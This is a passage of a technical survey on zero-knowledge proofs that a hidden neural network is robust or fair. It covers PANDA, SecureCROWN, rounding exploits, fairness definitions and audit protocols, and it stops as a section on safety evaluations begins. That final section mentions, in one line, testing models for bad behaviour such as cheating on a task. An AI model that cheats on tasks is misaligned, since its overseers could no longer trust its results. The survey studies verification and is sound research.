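ReLU is simple to handle because its graph consists of two straight pieces and bends upwards. A line that meets the graph at both $l$ and $u$ never falls below it between those points, so the owner can prove the upper line valid with two equations, one for each endpoint. In the small network, $0.5z + 0.25$ equals 0 at $z = -0.5$ and 0.5 at $z = 0.5$, matching ReLU at both. For the lower line, the owner proves that the intercept is zero and that $a(a-1) = 0$, so the slope $a$ is 0 or 1. Both slopes are valid over any range, because ReLU is never below 0 and never below $z$. To allow slopes in between, as α,β-CROWN does, the owner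 replaces $a(a-1) = 0$ with a range check on $a$.

The sigmoid and tanh functions are S-shaped, bending upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, so a candidate upper line can pass the tests at both ends of a range and still fall below the function in between. For example, on the range from −1 to 1, the line $0.75z + 0.05$ is above tanh at the left end (−0.70 against −0.76) and at the right end (0.80 against 0.76), but below it at $z = 0.55$ (0.46 against 0.50).

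The gap between line and curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope, so such a crossing must show up at one of these points. The slope of an S-shaped function rises to a peak at zero and then falls, so it takes any given value below the peak exactly twice, at $z_1$ to the left of zero and $z_2$ to the right. Checking $l$, $u$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ is therefore enough for the whole range. For a slope of 0.75, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are −0.55 and 0.55. The line $0.75z + 0.09$ passes at all four points; at $z_2$, the line is at 0.502 and the curve is at 0.500. The owner supplies $z_1$ and $z_2$ as part of the witness and uses lookup tables to prove the values of the function and its slope there.

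When $z_1$ or $z_2$ lies outside the range, the line may cross the curve there and still be a valid bound. For example, the line $0.8z + 0.04$ is a valid upper bound on the range from −1 to 0.2, although at $z_2 = 0.48$ it is at 0.425, below tanh at 0.447. The owner could declare that $z_2$ is beyond $u$ and skip the test, but the ranges depend on the hidden weights, so making such a declaration for every neuron would disclose something about each range.

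Zhong and colleagues replace the declaration with one inequality that every neuron has to satisfy:

$$(u - z_2)\,\bigl(\text{line at } z_2 - \sigma(z_2)\bigr) \;\geq\; 0.$$

If $z_2$ is inside the range, the first factor is positive, so the line must be on or above the curve there. In the example, the factors are about −0.28 and −0.02, so their product is positive and the line passes. The inspector learns that the inequality holds but not which case applies. For the upper line, the test at $z_1$ needs no such product, because the lines that CROWN chooses always pass without one. The tests for the lower line mirror these.

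However, some valid lines fail the inequality. On the same range, $0.8z + 0.1$ is also a correct upper bound, but it lies above tanh at $z_2$, so the product is negative. This doesn't affect the owner in practice, because Zhong and colleagues prove that every line CROWN's procedure selects satisfies all the conditions.

### What PANDA proved, and at what cost

Zhong and colleagues ran 100 tests on most networks and one on the Adult network, which predicts income. They produced proofs only for claims that ordinary CROWN had already certified. The image classifiers, which come from the original CROWN experiments, read handwritten MNIST digits and were tested only on images they classified correctly. The medical networks sort queries into high and low risk, the robot-detection networks separate human from machine text, and the LunarLander network chooses actions for a landing craft.

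| Network (layers × neurons per hidden layer) | Activation | Claims proved | CROWN alone | Proving | Checking | Proof size | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | ReLU | 97 | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.02% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | ReLU | 100 | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | −0.01% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | sigmoid | 97 | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 2.48% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | tanh | 99 | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 6.33% |
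| Medical queries, 2 × 128 | ReLU | 54 | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | −0.05% |
| Robot detection, 2 × 128 | ReLU | 3 | 0.00014 s | 20 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | −0.29% |
| LunarLander, 3 × 64 | ReLU | 18 | 0.00008 s | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB | −0.09% |
| Adult, 8 and 2 neurons | ReLU | 1 | 0.00001 s | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB | −12.60% |

The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters. All the times are for a single processor core, so an owner with many cores could prove many claims at once. Lookups take most of the time, as they do in proofs for GPT-2. On a ReLU network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, they account for 62 per cent of the proving time and the matrix products for 8 per cent. Proving time grows quickly with depth because each new layer adds another backward pass through all the earlier ones. With 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, proving takes 42 seconds for two layers, 102 for three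 and 226 for four. Widening the hidden layer of a two-layer network from 20 neurons to 1,024 less than doubles the time, because most of the time at that scale is fixed overhead.

On the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, proving takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN, and checking the proof takes 20 to 50 times as long. For the largest ReLU network, an inspector with the weights could run CROWN in under half a second, while checking the proof takes almost ten seconds. Many uses of zkSNARKs save the verifier work, but here the inspector does more work than running CROWN directly would take, and the only benefit is keeping the owner's network secret.

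The measured program does not yet provide that secrecy. For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues built it with sumcheck, commitment and lookup components that are not zero-knowledge, and they warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They estimate that zero-knowledge versions would increase proving time by a small constant factor. The times in the table therefore underestimate those of a system that could protect a confidential model.

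Zhong and colleagues found only one earlier system suitable for a direct comparison, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). *FairProof* proved a fairness property that reduces to local robustness, on networks with at most ten hidden neurons. Its method moves through the regions of input space in which a ReLU network is linear, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. On the Adult network, FairProof took 66 seconds to produce a proof, including 9 seconds of preparation that an owner does only once, while PANDA took 35 seconds. FairProof's proofs were much smaller, at 19 kilobytes against 4 megabytes, and the inspector could check them in 0.02 seconds instead of 1.2.

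That comparison rests on one test, and on a preparation program that Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite because Yadav and colleagues never released theirs. If the zero-knowledge components double PANDA's running time, its lead on this network disappears. These caveats are much less likely to explain the difference in scale. On the smallest MNIST network, with 20 hidden neurons, FairProof's preparation took 32 minutes. Of the five proofs then attempted, four ran for more than an hour without finishing and one ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes. PANDA proved the same kind of claim in 23 seconds.

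### Rounding

PANDA's drift is the difference between its final bound and the one ordinary CROWN computes. It was below 0.3 per cent on the ReLU networks at 14 bits of precision, rose to 6 per cent for tanh, and reached 12.6 per cent on the Adult network at 8 bits. Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA certified every claim CROWN certified, and they suggest using more bits where the drift is too large.

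This is good evidence that rounding rarely prevents an honest owner from getting a certificate. It is much weaker evidence that rounding never produces a false certificate, because PANDA ran only on claims that CROWN had already accepted. The results therefore could not include a claim that CROWN rejects and PANDA accepts. Such an error is possible in principle. For example, if the circuit rounds an upper bound of 7.9 units down to 7, the result may no longer be an upper bound.

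An accepted proof shows that the whole-number constraints hold, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established that these constraints imply robustness even for the whole-number network, let alone for the floating-point original. Azkaban, a system from the same year, provably bounds the rounding error. Ordinary verifiers also have this problem. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic while the tools and the networks run in floating point, so the status of an input very close to the boundary can depend on the software that evaluates it.

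### Coverage

Each proof covers one box around one input. Proving robustness at 10,000 inputs on the largest ReLU network would take about 26 days on one core and produce 170 gigabytes of files. An owner who selects the inputs can publish only the successes, so the inspector should choose them after the owner has committed to the weights.

Even then, a missing proof is hard to interpret. CROWN certified only 3 of 100 claims on the robot-detection network. Some of the other 97 may have failed because a small change to the input really does alter the label, and others because the lines were too loose. An owner who knows of a real weakness can blame loose lines, and the inspector can't tell the difference from the proofs alone. PANDA can accommodate better slopes, but it can't prove claims that need branch and bound.

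The boxes can also be very small. Zhang and colleagues certified an average radius of about 0.01 on the four-layer MNIST network with ReLU. If black is 0 and white is 1, with 255 brightness steps between them, that is about two and a half steps. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, the average was 0.0017, less than half a step. If images store brightness in whole steps, a box that small around one image contains no others. The networks may be robust over larger boxes, but CROWN did not certify this.

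The parties must judge for themselves how well a box represents the changes that matter, because the proof does not establish this. In Zhong and colleagues' hospital example, a typo or a synonym in the reported symptoms should not change the risk rating. Someone has to decide how to encode patients' words as numbers, and the encoding of a synonym may fall outside the box. Slightly rotating or shifting an image can also change many pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$.

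Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such certificates should not be treated as security at all. An attacker may have altered $x_0$ before it was certified, in which case the certificate covers the wrong label. A useless classifier that returns the same label for every input would be certified everywhere. They add that certificates help attackers by revealing regions where a search for adversarial examples would fail, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Zero knowledge does not hide these regions, because $x_0$ and $\varepsilon$ are part of the public statement. An owner who restricted access in this way would lose one of PANDA's main attractions, that anyone can check its proofs.

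An inspector may also want to keep the box secret from the owner. SecureCROWN, the system in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), allows this by having the two parties run CROWN jointly on encrypted or otherwise protected data, without showing the owner the input or the inspector the weights. Its privacy guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and a third party cannot check the result. A dishonest owner could depart from the calculation, which PANDA's proofs are designed to prevent.

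## What other formal guarantees can be proved about hidden weights?

Azkaban (Das, Ng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs for an analysis called abstract interpretation, which runs a network on sets of numbers instead of single numbers. It also bounds the rounding error, which PANDA does not bound.

The simplest sets are intervals. The earlier network has an input $x$ between 0 and 1, two identical neurons $h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and the margin $0.4 - h_1 + h_2$. Each neuron outputs a number between 0 and 0.5, so the margin is at least $0.4 - 0.5 + 0 = -0.1$. CROWN gave the same bound because it also ignores that the two neurons are always equal. More elaborate sets track some of these relationships between neurons. Whichever sets the owner uses, a circuit only has to check that each set contains every value the previous one can produce.

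### How rounding can overturn a certificate

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the margin is $0.5 - 0.51x$. At $x = 1$ the margin is −0.01, so the network is not robust. Multiplying the coefficients by 32 and rounding to whole numbers turns both 0.5 and 0.51 into 16. The whole-number margin is then $16 - 16x$, which is never negative for $x$ in this range. A proof of robustness would therefore be correct for the whole-number network even though the original network is not robust.

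A bound on the rounding error prevents this. Rounding to the nearest whole number moves each of the two constants by at most half a unit, and $x$ is at most 1, so the original margin can be up to one unit lower than the whole-number margin. If the circuit requires a margin of at least one unit instead of zero, this network correctly fails, but so do some robust networks. For example, the margin $0.51 - 0.5x$ never drops below 0.01, but it also becomes $16 - 16x$. A finer scale gives the correct result for both networks. At 1,024, the lowest margins are −10 units for the first network and +10 for the second, and the error is still at most one unit.

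Deep networks are harder, because each layer can magnify the errors of the others. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* analyses this error growth for a version of CROWN. Let $\rho$ be the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of layers if $\rho$ is below 1, but exponentially with depth if $\rho$ is above 1. The errors measured in tests were far below this worst case, so a circuit that demanded the full worst-case allowance might reject many sound claims.

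Even a perfect bound of this type only relates the whole-number network to the same network computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network usually runs in floating point, where the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 in this format and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0.

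A dishonest owner could exploit the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic. Let one neuron compute $x + 100{,}000{,}000$, and let a neuron in the next layer subtract 100,000,000 and output the result $s$. In exact arithmetic $s = x$, so the margin $0.1 + s - x$ is always 0.1, and CROWN certifies it. In 32-bit floating point, rounding makes $s = 0$ at $x = 1$, so the margin there is −0.9. A whole-number circuit with room for such large numbers also computes $s = x$, so the owner gets a valid proof about a network that fails in use. The inspector could block this trick by requiring the claim to include a limit on the size of the weights, but the general danger remains. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that numerical errors can invalidate robustness claims, as *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

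*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the certifier's own calculation. A sound certificate for the network in use has to account for both. Some ordinary verifiers based on abstract interpretation, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, already account for floating-point execution. An owner could in principle prove such an analysis in zero knowledge. Differential verification bounds how far a network and its quantised copy can differ over a region of inputs, but the tools assume that both run in exact arithmetic.

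The owner can also avoid the gap by deploying the whole-number copy, but would lose accuracy, by an amount like that measured for Sable. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) lists this loss of precision among the main drawbacks of current proofs of single outputs.

### Computing the bound jointly

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* describes SecureCROWN, a computation that the owner and the inspector run jointly and that produces no proof. The owner splits each weight into two shares that add up to it, each a random number on its own, then keeps one and sends the other to the inspector. The inspector splits $x_0$, $\varepsilon$ and the choice of labels in the same way.

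Each party can add shared numbers without help. To multiply two shared numbers $x$ and $y$, the parties use shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $ab$, which a third party, the dealer, has given them. They reveal $x - a$ and $y - b$ to each other and use these differences to compute shares of $xy$. Neither party learns anything about $x$ or $y$ from the differences, because neither knows $a$ or $b$. The dealer knows both, so a dealer who colluded with one party could expose the other's secrets. Trusted hardware could replace the dealer, or the two parties could generate the random numbers with another protocol.

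At the end, the owner sends its share of the bound to the inspector, who adds it to their own. The owner learns neither the input nor the result, while the inspector learns the bound itself, not just a yes or no. Since $\varepsilon$ is secret from the owner, an inspector could set it to almost zero, and the bound would then nearly equal the difference between two of the network's scores at $x_0$. Many such answers could help an inspector copy the network.

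The security argument assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Suppose the arithmetic wraps round at 1,000 and the true bound is −3, represented as 997. The owner's share is 412 and the inspector's is 585. If the owner sends 422 instead, the inspector gets 1,007, which wraps round to 7, and concludes that the network is robust. The owner can do this without knowing the true bound, and 422 looks as random to the inspector as 412. The owner could also have shared the weights of a different network, because the protocol doesn't tie the shares to a commitment.

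Extra checks on every shared number would catch an altered share. To estimate the overhead, the developers ran the same algorithm in general-purpose software on a network with five layers of 256 neurons. The checks raised the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN itself, without the checks, needs 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes, so a purpose-built version with checks might be much faster and use much less traffic, but nobody has built one. The checks would still not catch a substituted network, so the owner would also have to prove that the shares match $c$.

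Third parties cannot check the result, because either party could have written a convincing record of the exchange using only its own input and result. If an inspector published the record of a failed check, others could not tell whether it was invented. PANDA produces proofs that third parties can check, which matters if states are to exchange certificates.

SecureCROWN's tests are more informative than PANDA's in one respect, because they included many claims that CROWN does not certify. SecureCROWN and CROWN gave the same verdict every time, on all eight networks. However, one step of the protocol is unsound. To avoid dividing by zero, the protocol adds 0.0001 to a denominator, which makes the upper line over each undecided ReLU neuron slightly too flat. For an input range from −0.5 to 0.5, the line reaches 0.49995 at the right end, where the neuron outputs 0.5. The developers acknowledge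 that this could change a verdict when the margin is very close to zero, and leave the fix for later.

The largest network tested has ten layers of 200 neurons and just under a million weights. Proving one claim took 151 to 200 seconds, depending on the connection, and 604 megabytes of traffic. It also used 31 gigabytes of random numbers, which the dealer must prepare again for each claim.

### Testing random points

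*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) has the owner prove the network's outputs on randomly generated inputs instead of analysing the whole box. The inputs come from verifiable randomness, so the owner cannot simply pick favourable ones. This needs only proofs of single outputs, so it could work for networks on which CROWN's bounds are too loose to be useful. In experiments on small synthetic networks, the system could tell fair networks from unfair ones.

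The result is statistical, like a score on a test set. If 3,000 random tests all pass, the label probably changes in less than 0.1 per cent of the box. But an attacker doesn't choose points at random, and in high dimensions this makes a large difference. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the network's margin at $x_0$ is $200\varepsilon$, and the margin falls by $\delta$ whenever any one pixel rises by $\delta$. If each pixel moves by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the changes mostly cancel, and the chance that the margin turns negative is less than one in 100 billion. An attacker who raises every pixel by $0.26\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by about $204\varepsilon$ and changes the label. No practical number of random tests would reveal this, but CROWN would not certify the box.

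If the test points came from a hash of the owner's commitment, the owner could keep recommitting until the points missed the model's failures, much as a cheating prover can retry against the Fiat–Shamir transform. A model that fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs would pass a 3,000-point test on about one attempt in 20.

### One limit for every input

A limit on how fast a network's scores can change, known as a Lipschitz bound, covers all inputs. ReLU never magnifies a change, so the bound can be computed from the weights alone. In the network with margin $0.4 - h_1 + h_2$, the first layer passes on a change in $x$ at its original size, and the margin can at most double it. A change of 0.5 lowers the margin by at most 1. The margin is only 0.4 before the change, so this method fails to certify the network, and by more than CROWN does.

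In exchange, it would suit zero-knowledge proofs well, because an owner could prove the limit once for the weights behind $c$, and each new certificate would then need only a proof of the scores at $x_0$. Such certification programs already exist for networks whose training keeps the limit low. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) formally verify one of them in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, to rule out errors in the program itself.

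### Hiding a formal proof

The most general approach extends PANDA's idea of proving the finished certificate correct instead of proving the search that found it. Some verifiers output a formal proof, which a much simpler program, the checker, can verify step by step. The owner then claims to know weights $W$ committed to in $c$ and a formal proof, accepted by the checker, that $W$ has the property. Only the checker has to be written as a circuit, so the search can include branch and bound.

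Marabou, a robustness verifier, writes its proofs as trees. The earlier margin $0.2 - h_1 + h_2$ needs a split, so its tree has one branch for each state of the first neuron.

- If it is inactive, $h_1 = 0$. Since $h_2$ is never negative, the margin is at least 0.2.
- If it is active, $h_1 = x - 0.5$. Since $h_2$ is never below $x - 0.5$, the margin is again at least 0.2.

The checker verifies a little linear arithmetic in each branch and confirms that the branches cover every case. Trees for real networks can be far larger, because every undecided neuron may need a split. Forty such neurons can produce $2^{40}$ branches, or about a trillion. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose shortening the proofs by merging neurons that behave alike, in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. One proof would show that the smaller network has the property,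 and another that its possible outputs include all those of the original. They had not yet implemented or measured this.

Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge checkers for formal proofs, but have applied them to subjects other than neural networks. ZKUNSAT (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) proves that no assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and reveals only the dimensions of the hidden proof. Its tests included formulas about Linux drivers. A quantised network can also be written as such a formula, but an 8-bit multiplication takes hundreds of logic gates, so PANDA's largest network would need a formula with roughly a billion clauses or more. ZKSMT (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) adds arithmetic on whole numbers, which suits networks better because a ReLU network is linear in each branch of the tree. Its tests used formulas from software verification.

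zkPi (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) does the same for Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. It handled more than half of the theorems in Lean's standard library, but only about one in seven in mathlib, a much larger collection of mathematics, with a limit of a few minutes per theorem.

TorchLean could supply theorems about networks. George and colleagues define a network once in Lean and can then interpret that definition in exact numbers, 32-bit floating point or intervals. Outside programs such as CROWN can produce a certificate, which Lean checks against the definition. This guards against certificates that are valid but apply to the wrong computation, for example because the verifier and the deployed program pad their inputs differently. The proof does not cover the fast GPU routines that run the network.

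Combining TorchLean with zkPi would not by itself hide the weights. zkPi hides the proof but publishes the theorem, and a theorem about a particular network normally contains its weights. The owner would instead have to prove that the weights committed to in $c$ have the property. Lean would then have to check the calculation of $c$ from millions of weights as well as the robustness argument.

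## Can a hidden model be proved fair?

Researchers have published zero-knowledge proofs about the fairness of hidden models since 2023. Local robustness has one standard definition, but fairness has several, and they conflict. An owner can therefore prove that a model is fair under one definition when the inspector had another in mind.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay it. Network A approves exactly the 90 people who would repay. Network B approves 45 men, all of whom would repay, and 45 women, of whom 30 would. Demographic parity compares approval rates, and its gap is

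$$\bigl|\,P(\text{approved} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{woman})\,\bigr|,$$

which is 0.3 for A and 0 for B. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. A approves all of them, so its gap is 0. B approves 75 per cent of such men and all such women, so its gap is 0.25. The owner of either network could prove a gap of zero by picking the definition.

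Both definitions concern groups and guarantee nothing to a particular applicant. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people get the same decision.

### Comparing one applicant with similar people

FairProof, built by Yadav and colleagues, proves individual fairness for one applicant at a time. It proves that the network gives the same decision to everyone whose non-sensitive features lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the applicant's, whatever their sex, race or other sensitive features. The applicant receives a proof of $\varepsilon$ along with the decision.

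Yadav and colleagues turn fairness into a robustness question by fixing the sensitive features. The model's owner sets sex to "man" and finds the distance from the applicant's other features to the nearest point where the decision changes. The owner then repeats this for "woman" and reports the smaller distance. If there are several sensitive features, the owner runs one search for each combination of values.

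Each search moves through the regions of input space in which the ReLU network is linear. Each region has flat sides and corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive neurons. The search starts in the applicant's region, lists its sides by distance from the applicant and crosses the nearest one, which switches one neuron on or off. It adds the new region's sides to the list and continues until the nearest side on the list is one where the decision changes.

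The owner proves only the steps the search took. The starting region must match the applicant's data, each new region must differ from its neighbour in one neuron, every crossing must be at the nearest side, and the two labels must tie at the last crossing. Proving the exact distance to a side takes a lot of computation, so the owner uses the distance to the unbounded plane that contains the side. That distance is never larger, so the reported $\varepsilon$ may be too small but not too large.

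Ten neurons have at most 1,024 patterns, twenty have about a million and thirty about a billion. The owner has to compute a reference point for every region before deployment, which is why FairProof stalled on the 20-neuron network in the comparison with PANDA. On a German credit data set, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kilobytes. It also revealed how many sides the search had crossed. For larger networks, Yadav and colleagues suggest proving fairness for the final layers only. Such a proof would not check the earlier layers, which may already have mixed the applicant's sex into every number they pass on.

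The reduction to robustness also requires the owner to prove that the network makes the same decision for both sexes at the applicant's own data, which the algorithm in the body of the paper does not check. Take a network that approves men with an income above 3 and women with an income above 4. At an income of 3.5, a man gets the loan and a woman does not. That income is 0.5 from the threshold for each sex, so the smaller distance is 0.5 and the certificate wrongly suggests that the network is fair to this applicant. The missing check would take one more output proof for each sensitive value.

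A small $\varepsilon$ is not evidence of discrimination either. If the income limit is 3 for everyone, an applicant with an income of 3.01 gets $\varepsilon = 0.01$, even though sex plays no part in the decision.

The owner cannot choose favourable data here, because the data come from the applicant. The owner could still benefit from the choice of sensitive features and distance, which Yadav and colleagues leave to an expert in the field. If the sensitive features include ethnicity but not postcode, a network that rejects most people from certain districts can get a valid certificate for every rejection.

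### Auditing the decisions that customers received

A claim about approval rates depends on the population, so it can be tested as a score claim over a test set, with the gap between the groups as the score. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting certificate may not hold for new people if the owner knew the test data in advance. The paper examines nine proof systems and finds six at least partly vulnerable. Its remedy is the order that any score claim needs, in which the owner commits to the model before it is tested on fresh data. With 10,000 fresh records, an inspector can certify an error rate to within four percentage points, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong verdict. The inspector cannot safely use the same records again, since the owner has now seen them.

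OATH, which Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) present in *OATH*, uses the customers' own queries as the test data. It works as follows.

1. The owner commits to the model and proves that its parity gap is at most a public limit $\theta$ on a data set that the owner chose.
2. Each customer sends a query, receives an ordinary answer without a proof, and sends the inspector a hash of the query and the answer. The customer and the owner also exchange signatures, so that the inspector can tell who is at fault if their records disagree.
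3. At the audit, the owner commits to the full list of queries and answers and proves that the parity gap over the list is at most $\theta$.
4. The inspector draws a random sample from each group. For every sampled query, the owner proves that the committed model gives the recorded answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

The claim is therefore about the decisions that real customers received. It allows for a small error, because the owner might have altered records that the sample missed. Changing one answer in a group of $N$ people moves that group's approval rate by $1/N$. To misstate the gap by $\varepsilon$, the owner must alter at least a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the records in one of the groups. A sample of $\nu$ records from that group misses all of them with probability at most

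$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}.$$

With 3,800 records from each group, an owner who hides one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. An owner who hides a quarter of a point has a chance of just under 1 per cent. These probabilities do not depend on the total number of queries.

Sampling each group separately is necessary when one group is small. Suppose women made 10,000 of a million queries. Altering 100 of their records would shift the women's approval rate by one point. A sample of 7,600 queries from the whole million would miss all 100 almost half the time, while a sample of 3,800 from the women's queries would contain about 38 of the altered records.

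Customers wait about a quarter of a second, since they receive no proof. The audit took about 5,000 seconds for logistic regression, a model with a single layer. For a network with 42.5 million parameters and a million queries, Franzese and colleagues estimate a total of about 115 days of computing, compared with 17 years if every answer were proved.

An owner could choose an unrepresentative data set in step 1. Franzese and colleagues answer that the audit would then expose the gap in the real decisions, so the owner has an incentive to choose well. They considered having the inspector supply the data, but found this resource-intensive and open to abuse by a dishonest inspector. Under their approach, though, the audit exposes the gap only after customers have received the unfair decisions.

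The guarantee also assumes that nobody colludes, that customers do not lie about themselves and that the owner cannot invent customers. Without the last assumption, an owner could pad the list with fictitious women and approve them all. Franzese and colleagues rely on legal penalties and on identity checks outside the protocol. The later version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), calls the result an online fairness certificate because it concerns data that arrive during deployment, but the certificate still does not cover future customers.

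### A bound from the weights

*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) computes a fairness score $B$ from the committed weights and two public statistics for each input feature, so it needs neither a test set nor output proofs. The first statistic, $\delta$, is the difference between the two groups' averages, and the second, $\Delta$, is the largest amount by which anyone differs from their own group's average. The owner proves that a stated formula gives $B$, and a theorem guarantees that no population with those statistics has a gap larger than $B$.

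Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Its score is

$$B = \tfrac14\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Bigr| + \tfrac12\sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i .$$

With one feature, a weight of 2, $\delta = 0.3$ and $\Delta = 3$, the score is $0.15 + 3 = 3.15$. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so every model satisfies this bound. The second term is 3 because it treats every person as being as far from the average as possible, in whichever direction widens the gap.

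In a deep network, each layer can magnify the previous layer's bound. The calculation uses the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch any list of numbers, which is slow to compute inside a circuit. The owner therefore computes it outside the circuit, using a set of directions called eigenvectors and the stretch in each one. The owner then proves that these directions and stretches are consistent with the weights. A dishonest owner could list a direction with a small stretch several times and omit the direction with the largest stretch. The circuit prevents this by checking that the directions are at right angles to one another, apart from small rounding errors.

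Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained three deep networks on each of three data sets. For each data set, the table gives the measured parity gap and the proved score of the least fair and the fairest networks.

| Data set | Gap, least fair | Score | Gap, fairest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.138 | 98 | 0.007 | 55 |
| German (credit) | 0.087 | 2,022 | 0.014 | 301 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 0.249 | 173 | 0.000 | 10 |

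Every score is above 1, including those for logistic regression, so none of the proofs limits the gap. Zhang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and call tight bounds an open problem. They propose using the score to compare networks with the same layout and statistics, or scaling it against reference scores from public models. The scores fall as the gaps fall, but unevenly. On the Adult data, the middle network has a gap of 0.095, more than 13 times the fairest network's, but its score is only slightly higher, at 57 compared with 55.

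The owner can also lower the score without changing any decisions. In the example above, suppose the service approves everyone whose output exceeds one half. Dividing the weight by 100 moves all outputs closer to one half, but the same people stay above it. The score drops from 3.15 to about 0.03. The theorem still holds because it bounds the difference between the groups' average outputs. That difference equals the difference in approval rates only if the service approves each person at random, with the output as the probability of approval. An inspector would need a claim about the decisions themselves.

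FairZK produced a proof for a network with 47.3 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop. The proof was about 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check. Zhang, Dong and colleagues report no score for this network, which they trained on the Adult data only to test speed. The result shows that an owner can prove the formula for a network of that size, but not that the formula is a useful measure of its fairness. OATH would take an estimated 115 days for a network of similar size, but it would establish the real gap to within about a point.

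The statistics could come from a census office, but the bound would then apply only if the service's customers resemble the census population. A third party could also hold a secret data set and prove that it calculated the statistics correctly. The model's owner never sees the records, so the third party can reuse them to test other models.

### Certifying the training

In *Confidential-PROFITT*, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) apply the proof to a model's training because, they argue, an audit of a finished model depends heavily on the choice of test samples. Their models are decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. They designed learning algorithms that build fair trees, and the owner proves that the committed tree came from such an algorithm. On four data sets, the proof took less than two minutes for demographic parity and for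 equalized odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups, both among people who merit approval and among those who do not.

The claim concerns the owner's training data, which the inspector does not see. Franzese and colleagues object that a dishonest owner can assemble a data set on which the fairness conditions are easy to meet, and then treat real customers unfairly. Luck and colleagues therefore rate Confidential-PROFITT as not resilient to this problem, and FairProof and OATH as resilient. Fresh test data do not solve this problem for a proof of training, because the owner necessarily supplies the training data. For a similar proof about privacy, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but they leave an efficient design to later work.

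*Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* (2024) offers proofs of fairness that anyone can check, not just one auditor. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves correct training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Its definition of soundness requires only that the owner know some data set from which the algorithm produces the model, so the proof does not restrict the choice of data or show that the model is fair.

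### Choosing the metric

Even with honest data, an owner who picks the groups can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of young men, young women, old men and old women, and approves every young man and every old woman but nobody else. Men and women have the same approval rate, and so do young and old. The lender can prove that the parity gap is zero for both sex and age, even though it rejects every young woman. A proof that treated the four combinations as separate groups would expose this.

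An owner can also leave some people out of the count. *Confidential Guardian*, by Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, describes how an institution could discriminate by having its model decline to decide, on the pretext that it is uncertain. If a lender approves 30 women, rejects 10 and leaves 60 without a decision, the approval rate is 75 per cent among women who got a decision and 30 per cent among all who applied. The public statement has to specify which rate it refers to.

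Some definitions of fairness conflict in practice as well as in principle. In step 1 of OATH, the model's owner adjusts the model by giving each group its own cut-off score. If the cut-off is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, a woman with a score of 0.45 gets the loan and a man with the same score does not. This adjustment can close the parity gap, but it violates FairProof's definition for any applicant whose score lies between the two cut-offs. Franzese and colleagues consider both group and individual fairness important, and OATH supports four metrics of group fairness. The inspector still has to choose between the definitions before the owner offers a proof.

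## Which AI safety evaluations can be turned into a proof?

A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, or for bad behaviour, such as cheating on a task. The model's owner can prove the result without revealing the weights if the evaluation meets four conditions.

- The owner commits to the weights before seeing the test.
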